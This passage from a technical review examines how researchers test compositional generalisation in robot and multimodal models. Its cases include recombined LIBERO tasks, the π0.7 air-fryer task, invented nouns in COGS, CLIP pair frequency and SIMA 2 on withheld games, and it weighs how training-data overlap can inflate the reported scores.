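Three other studies from 2026 tried to improve performance on recombined LIBERO tasks. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, trained policies on synthesised demonstrations. Yang and colleagues changed how a policy learns from existing demonstrations. Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, built policies on a model that predicts video.

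Their scores are not directly comparable because the test tasks differ, and so does what each method knew about them in advance.

| Study | Test tasks | Ordinary π0.5 | With the remedy | Information about the test combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 tasks with one change each | 39.0% | 94.5% | The right object and destination, with exact positions |
| Peng and colleagues | Recombined Spatial and Goal suites | 35.5% and 46.6% | 88.2% and 95.6% | Synthesised demonstrations |
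| Yang and colleagues | 12 pairs of cubes and plates | 8.4% | 84.2% | The instructions, without demonstrations |
| Mishra and colleagues | Recombined Spatial, Object and Goal suites | 26.8% | 59.4%, with a different policy | None in training, but test scores informed the design |

#### Training on synthesised combinations

Peng and colleagues start from a technique by Quanyi Li, who also designed the recombined suites. For each training task, they average the policy's internal activity at the words of the instruction. Call these averages T₁ and T₂ for two tasks. While the arm moves, they change the current activity h as follows:

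h ← h + (1 − 2α) × (T₁ − T₂)

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during the trial. A low α pushes the policy towards the first task and away from the second, and a high α does the opposite. The arm might start as if putting the cream cheese in the bowl, then switch to the movement for putting something on the cabinet.

Using the technique this way during the test, without retraining, raised π0's success rate from 2.0% to 81.0% on the recombined Spatial suite and from 16.0% to 85.0% on the Goal suite. Like the ReGuide results, this suggests that the policy already had most of the skills it needed. However, someone still has to choose which two tasks to blend.

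Peng and colleagues instead saved the successful attempts as demonstrations, about 30 to 40 per task, and trained the policy on them. This raised π0's scores to 85.9% and 90.5%, and π0.5's to those in the table. However, they appear to have made demonstrations for the same recombined tasks that they tested. If so, those combinations were no longer held out. The method can fill known gaps in a training set with little effort, at least in simulation, but the result doesn't show that the policy can handle combinations nobody anticipated.

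#### Matching skills across demonstrations

To test their own remedy, Yang and colleagues built new tasks in LIBERO's simulator, with four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. The demonstrations covered only matching colours, such as putting the blue cube on the blue plate. The test used the other 12 pairs.

This split has the same flaw as training only on red balls and blue mugs, because each colour word identified the whole task. The score of 8.4% after ordinary fine-tuning partly reflects that ambiguity. π0.5 scored 46.3% when fine-tuning trained only a small number of added parameters in its image-and-text model, perhaps because it kept more of its pretraining. π0 and GR00T N1.7 scored below 3% with the same method.

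The CRAFT method takes an image from a demonstration and attaches an instruction for an undemonstrated pair. Suppose the image shows the arm reaching for the blue cube, and the new instruction is to put the red cube on the green plate. No demonstration shows how to follow that instruction from there, but another one shows the arm picking up a red cube. The network computes a code for the current skill from the image and instruction, and a code for the state of the scene from the image alone. CRAFT then combines the skill code for the new instruction with the scene code from the red-cube demonstration, and trains the skill code so that the two together predict that demonstration's movements.

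With CRAFT, π0.5 succeeded in 84.2% of trials on the 12 held-out pairs, GR00T N1.7 in 72.1% and π0 in 64.3%. When the task added a button press and used two colours instead of four, π0.5's success rate fell to 62.6%. On a real arm, CRAFT raised π0.5's successes on new pairs from 9 to 43 out of 60. On the trained pairs, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials both with and without CRAFT.

None of the 12 pairs appeared in the demonstrations, but CRAFT creates its new instructions from exactly those pairs, so their instructions did appear in training. A stricter test would keep a few pairs out of these instructions too. In simulation, the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test pairs, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores themselves.

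#### Policies built on video models

Mishra and colleagues replaced the image-and-text model with one that predicts how a video will continue, and trained a second network to turn the video model's internal predictions into movements. A video model might already be able to predict what putting cream cheese on a cabinet would look like, even without a robot demonstration.

That knowledge doesn't automatically reach the arm. Three earlier video-based policies averaged between 6.4% and 10.5% on the recombined suites, well below π0.5. In some of the failures that the researchers examined, the video model predicted the correct new task, but the movement network ignored the prediction and carried out an old one. To track this, they measured how much weight the movement network gave to the predicted future compared with the present image:

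Temporal ratio = attention to predicted frames / attention to the current frame

The ratio tended to be higher in successful trials. It rose while the arm was heading for an object or destination and fell during the grasp. The researchers therefore strengthened the influence of the instruction and the predicted video only when the ratio rose above its starting value. This increased average success from 55.7% to 59.4%. Strengthening them throughout the trial increased average success to 57.3% but reduced success on the standard tasks from 94.3% to 84.3%, probably because it disturbed the grasp.

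Most of the advantage over π0.5 therefore came from the policy's design, before any boost. One important choice was to adjust only a small share of the video model's parameters, which gave 55.7%, compared with 33.0% for fine-tuning the whole model. But the researchers compared dozens of settings on the recombined suites and reported the best setting's score on those same suites, so that score is probably partly due to luck.

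π0.5 did worst on the Object suite, which keeps the instructions and positions from training but swaps the objects, so the butter might be where the chocolate pudding used to be. π0.5 succeeded in 2.3% of these trials, while the best video-based policy succeeded in 40.0%. Emukpere and colleagues had seen the smaller SmolVLA fail in much the same way when familiar objects appeared in new regions, so a larger pretrained policy does not necessarily avoid the problem.

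On a real two-armed robot, the video-based policy succeeded in 50 of 60 trials with the boost and 43 without it, compared with 33 for π0.5. The tasks mixed trained and new pairings, and the researchers designed them so that a skilled policy that could not generalise would score about 50%. The lead over π0.5 is fairly clear, but seven extra successes are too few to show that the boost helped.

#### One remedy on two splits

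Two of the studies also tested a remedy from Fang, Feng and colleagues, which makes it possible to see how much the split matters. The method compares the movement a policy plans with the instruction, a₁, to the one it plans without it, a₀, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω × (a₁ − a₀)

If ω is 1, the policy behaves as usual, and larger values give the words more influence. On the 16 tasks from Zhang and colleagues, a larger ω raised π0.5's success only from 39.0% to 41.4%, while its success on unmodified tasks fell from 94.0% to 81.4%. On the coloured cubes and plates, a larger ω raised π0.5's success on new pairs from 46.3% to 66.5% and lowered its success on trained pairs by less than four percentage points.

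The two teams' experiments differ in more than the split, because they used different values of ω and Yang and colleagues trained a separate policy to supply a₀. But exaggerating the effect of an instruction can help only if the instruction already moves the arm in roughly the right direction. The version of π0.5 that scored 46.3% on new cube-and-plate pairs was already following many of the new instructions. With the same method, the version that started at 8.4% reached only 16.2% at best.

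## Testing models whose training data are too large to search

Researchers can use a game engine to find every simulated episode with an orange duck, but nobody can search all the web images used to pretrain a policy. If the policy picks out an orange duck, it may just be recognising something it saw in pretraining, even if its robot demonstrations contained no orange ducks.

The risk depends on the combination. Web pictures can show a model what an orange duck looks like, so they can spoil a test of colour and shape. They contain no commands for a robot's arm, so they are much less likely to teach a policy to lift something it has only pushed. DeepMind's game agent SIMA 2, which builds on Google's general-purpose model Gemini, gives some idea of the difference. *SIMA 2* reports that without any training on game actions, a small version of Gemini completed 3.2% of the tasks in the agent's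 ten training environments and a larger version 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts.

Pretraining also makes successes harder to interpret than failures. A model that fails on a combination has failed despite any help from pretraining, so the low scores of VLAs on recombined LIBERO tasks are still good evidence of a weakness. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* uses similar reasoning. The researchers could not rule out that their pretrained models had seen the withheld combinations, so they also scored the models on a random split. The models did clearly worse on the withheld combinations, so any earlier exposure had not been enough to close the gap.

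### Invented words in a text test

The effect is easier to measure in text, because researchers can replace a word with one that nobody has written before. Kim and colleagues did this in 2022 with COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns have only one role in the training sentences. For example, the network trains on "The hedgehog ate the cake", where the hedgehog is the subject, and then must translate "The girl saw the hedgehog", where it is the object.

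This is a fair test for a network that trains only on COGS. But Kim and colleagues tested T5, a language model pretrained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, which almost certainly included sentences about people seeing hedgehogs. When they replaced the nouns with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in the web text, T5's accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. When they used new tokens instead, added to T5's vocabulary after pretraining, accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%, depending on the tokens' starting values.

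The 83% includes some sentences with new structures. The table leaves those out and adds a second test, in which the same nouns appear in new sentences but keep their familiar role. The table's results for the new tokens use random starting values, which worked best.

| Model | Form of the noun | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | English word | 97% | 96% |
| T5 | Invented string | 70–78% | 74–80% |
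| T5 | New token | 79% | 37% |
| Smaller T5 | New token | 80% | 33% |
| Smaller T5 without pretraining | New token | 90% | 87% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. The table supports a narrower conclusion for the invented strings. T5 did no worse with them in the new role than in the familiar one, so the drop seems to have come from the strange word rather than the new combination. With new tokens, T5 did have trouble with the combination. But the same small network scored 87% without pretraining, so pretraining had apparently made new tokens harder to use. The drop of about 51 points with new tokens therefore doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone either.

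*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and confirmed the main pattern. Replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining. This is expected, because every word is equally unfamiliar to an untrained network.

### Familiar pairs in pictures

Some image-and-text models learned from public collections, which researchers can search. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched the data behind versions of CLIP trained on 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They counted an object as present if the caption named it and an image-recognition program also found it in the picture. They then selected test photos with object combinations that never occurred in the pretraining data, although each object did.

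Given a caption, CLIP found the right photo about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were, which Wiedemer and colleagues measure with the geometric mean of their frequencies:

f = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object occurs a million times and another 100 times, f is 10,000, whereas an ordinary average would be about 500,000. One rare object can therefore greatly lower a combination's f.

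Some of these combinations may not have been new. A photo of a dog on a sofa captioned "my dog" would not count as a dog with a sofa. The orange ducks in the background of the Playroom recordings raise the same problem. The test also doesn't require CLIP to link a property to an object. CLIP can find a photo of a dog and a sofa by looking for each separately, but if it searched for an orange duck that way, it might return a yellow duck beside an orange ball.

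Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested this kind of link in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. On synthetic images, the accuracy of nine versions of CLIP fell steadily as the pairs of attribute and object went from familiar to new. The researchers also examined an existing benchmark in which the model chooses between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They compared its captions with those in COCO, a collection of captioned photos that stood in for the models' later training data. The correct captions overlapped with pairs in COCO 79.8% of the time, against 41.8% for the wrong ones, so a model could often succeed by choosing the more familiar caption. Only 1.2% of the test samples contained no pair from COCO. When the researchers kept only samples in which familiarity didn't help identify the correct caption, the ranking of the methods changed.

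Familiarity is also a matter of degree. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures it with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose "orange" occurs in 1% of captions and "duck" in 0.1%. By chance, 10 captions in a million would contain both. PMI is zero if exactly 10 do, positive if more do and negative if fewer do. For CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned images, accuracy on synthetic images correlated strongly with PMI (0.97), and accuracy differed by 14% between the images with the highest 5% and lowest 5% of PMI values. The correlation was weaker but still clear, at 0.62 and 0.70, when larger models built on CLIP answered questions about images.

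CLIP can handle many pairs that were rare or absent in its training data, but it does better with common ones. A designer can't remove a pair such as "orange duck" from the web, but can use a public collection to choose a pair that is probably rare on the web.

### The robot and the air fryer

Robot data have also become too large to check by hand. *Riemann-1.0* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy trained on more than 230,000 hours of recordings, mostly videos of people, with about 20,000 hours from robots. At eight hours a day, watching all the recordings would take 79 years, and watching only the robot recordings would take nearly seven.

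π0.7, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, has a similarly mixed training set. It learned from demonstrations on many kinds of robot, recordings of earlier policies (including their failures), videos of people, and web data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report that it often succeeds in more than 90% of trials on tasks from training, compared with 60–80% on new tasks and new pairings of task and robot.

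They also say that they cannot be certain which tasks are new. Even if nobody deliberately collected data for a task, a related skill may appear in the data under another label or as part of something else. This makes the gap between the two ranges hard to interpret. Some of the "unseen" tasks may be partly familiar, which would make the gap too small, or they may be harder than the seen ones, which would make it too large.

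One of the new tasks was to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. After "a lot of searching", Physical Intelligence (*π0.7*, 2026) found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and another example in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company considers these episodes quite different from the test. It concluded that π0.7 had probably learned about air fryers from both robot data and the web.

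The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives a different account of the DROID example. In the company's video, that robot opens the air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Together, the known episodes cover opening the fryer, putting something in and closing it. Only the sweet potato, the robot and the complete sequence remain new.

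π0.7 also had trouble with the complete sequence. When simply told to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand". This shows that it could follow the steps in an unfamiliar setting, but the person had done the work of putting them together. The team later used these instructions to train a second policy that issued the steps automatically, and the robot then did about as well without a person. By that point, the sequence was in the training data.

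#### Is remixing enough?

Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may mainly be "remixing" skills from other situations, but argue that such remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. They add that the practical result is much the same whether a behaviour is truly new or recombines familiar parts. Either way, a user can ask for a task without first collecting demonstrations of it.

They are right that the parts don't need to be new, but the combination does, and their argument doesn't show that it is. If some episode labelled "tidy the kitchen" shows the same robot putting a potato in an air fryer, the policy could succeed by repeating what it learned there. This might not matter to a user, but it should matter to a researcher who wants to predict how the policy will do on the next thousand tasks, because most of those tasks may have no such episode in the training data.

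If researchers cannot establish that a task is absent from the training data, they need another standard of novelty. One option is to report the closest training episodes and list how they differ from the test, as with the air fryer. The result would then be about a particular change, such as a new object and a new robot, and readers could judge how large that change is.

### Substitutes for a clean split

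Researchers can also change the test or the training data so that the result depends less on knowing everything the model has encountered.

#### Searching the action data

Searching the robot data can prove that the combination is present but can rarely prove that it is absent. Suppose a team has a million episodes, watches 3,000 chosen at random and finds no air fryers. At 95% confidence, air fryers could still appear in up to about 0.1% of the data, or 1,000 episodes. Searching the labels covers every episode but misses those whose labels describe the objects differently or leave them out.

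The team also has to keep its own tests out of the training data. π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of earlier policies being evaluated, so each round of tests could have added the withheld tasks to the next training set. Ai and colleagues avoided this by leaving all recordings of generalisation tests out of the training data.

#### Invented words and objects

A robotics team could adapt the COGS experiment by making an oddly shaped object and giving it an invented name. The demonstrations would show the arm pushing this object and lifting others, and the test would be to lift the new object. Because its name is invented, the model could not have learned from a web page to connect that name with lifting.

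T5's trouble with invented nouns suggests that the team should also test the new name in its familiar role, by asking the arm to push the object in new layouts. If the arm fails at that too, the problem may be the name rather than the combination. Even with this check, the policy could lift the object by treating it as a strange kind of cup, which would be a sensible use of an old skill but would make the test easier than it looks.

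Ai and colleagues used a milder version of this idea. They found it hard to say how new an ordinary instruction was, so they wrote some deliberately unusual ones, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 followed these better than π0.5 and π0.6 did. Such a sentence is unlikely to be in the robot data, but a pretrained model has already learned that people eat soup with spoons, and "pick up the spoon" was among the ordinary instructions. The unusual instructions therefore test whether knowledge from pretraining can guide the arm, but not whether the arm can combine a familiar object with a new action.

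#### Instructions that reverse a habit

Another approach is to ask for the opposite of what the training data show. In π0.7's training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the "Reverse Bussing" test, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, scoring one point per item. A policy that repeated the training behaviour would score 0 out of 12, and one that chose a container at random would average 6. A score well above 6 is good evidence that the policy is following the instruction, even if the training data contain a few similar episodes.

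In a second test, "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge. The team had collected data only for the opposite direction. The scoring is less strict here, because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual task also involves. As the rules are written, a policy could earn 67% without moving the plate.

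Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests. On the microwave test, π0.7 needed a separate image generator to produce pictures of how the scene should look after the next step. The generator was pretrained on web images and videos, which may well have shown plates going into fridges. The result shows that the combined system can overcome a bias in the robot data, but the generator may have supplied part of the new combination.

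Reversal is a strong test of whether a policy follows instructions, but it covers only tasks with a clear habit to reverse. A policy could pass it and still fail on a pairing for which the training data established no habit.

#### Removing data and retraining

Retraining can show whether a part of the data matters, even if nobody knows exactly what is in it. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. They tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. The version without the diverse data did significantly worse on every task. The version without the random 20% lost just as much data, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

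There are two possible explanations. Diverse tasks may have taught the policy to recombine skills more flexibly. Or the diverse 20% is the part most likely to include something close to an unusual test task, such as a robot scooping sugar, so removing it may have taken away the closest training examples.

A larger version of the orange duck experiment could separate the two. Instead of removing the most diverse 20% of episodes, the team would remove every episode it could find that resembles the test task. If the resulting policy did as well as one trained with random episodes removed, it could not have depended much on the episodes resembling the test task. But this would leave the web pretraining data unchanged, and each new test would require training a large model again.

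#### A familiar task on a new robot

Some elements are much easier to track than others. A robotics team normally knows which robot made each recording, so it can check whether a particular robot ever did a particular task. If it never did, web pictures can't contain the missing commands either.

Ai and colleagues used this kind of combination when they tested π0.7 on folding a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. They had collected most of their laundry-folding data with a smaller two-armed robot and none with the industrial arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten people experienced at controlling the smaller robot succeeded in about 81% of their first attempts with the industrial arms. Each person made only three attempts, so the comparison could not detect a small difference.

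π0.7 also had to change how it moved. It grasped the cloth from directly above, whereas people controlling the smaller robot often tilted the gripper. This is stronger evidence of recombination than the air fryer, because the team could be more certain about what was missing from training. However, the new combination is between a task and a body, so success does not show that π0.7 can combine the words of an instruction in a new way.

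#### Withholding a whole environment

The simplest thing to withhold from a game agent's training is an entire game. The SIMA 2 team trained its agent in three research environments and seven commercial games, and kept two other games out of both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available in June 2024. The team chose it partly because it was recent enough to be new to Gemini as well. The other was Minecraft, which Gemini had already learned a lot about in pretraining.

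The Minecraft test had 50 task categories, with 15 starting conditions for each. SIMA 2 had some success in 26 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, had some success in only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. "Some success" is a generous standard, because an agent with a true success rate of 5% on a task has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. But the same standard applied to SIMA 1, so the difference between 26 and 2 is still large. SIMA 2's overall success rate was also more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

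The team also tested people who had experience with video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. They succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the games within two or three tasks. These figures show that the tests are hard for newcomers, but the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from a direct comparison with SIMA 2. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored poorly.

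These results are good evidence of broad transfer, since SIMA 2 could use what it had learned in other games despite unfamiliar graphics, menus and rules. Its knowledge of Minecraft probably helped, but the low scores of Gemini without game training suggest that this knowledge alone would not have been enough. The team did not report Gemini's scores without game training on the withheld games, so it is unclear how much prior knowledge and game training each contributed there.

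The results cannot show which combinations SIMA 2 fails on. A new game may contain many combinations that also appear in the training games. ASKA, for example, involves gathering resources, crafting, building and fighting, as several of the training games do, so an agent that gathers wood there may be carrying out a familiar instruction in a new setting. If it fails, the cause may be something other than a new combination, such as an unfamiliar menu.

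Tests in newly generated worlds have the same limitation. The team also tried SIMA 2 in realistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds on request. The exact scenes could not have been in the training data, but the agent mostly walked to landmarks, which was a familiar task.

To test a particular combination, such as mining coal, the team would have to use a game from training. It would remove every episode of mining coal from all ten environments, train an agent on the rest, and compare it with a control agent, as in the orange duck experiment. Gemini's own training data would still include text about coal mining, but the game's menus, graphics and controls would no longer be new to the agent.
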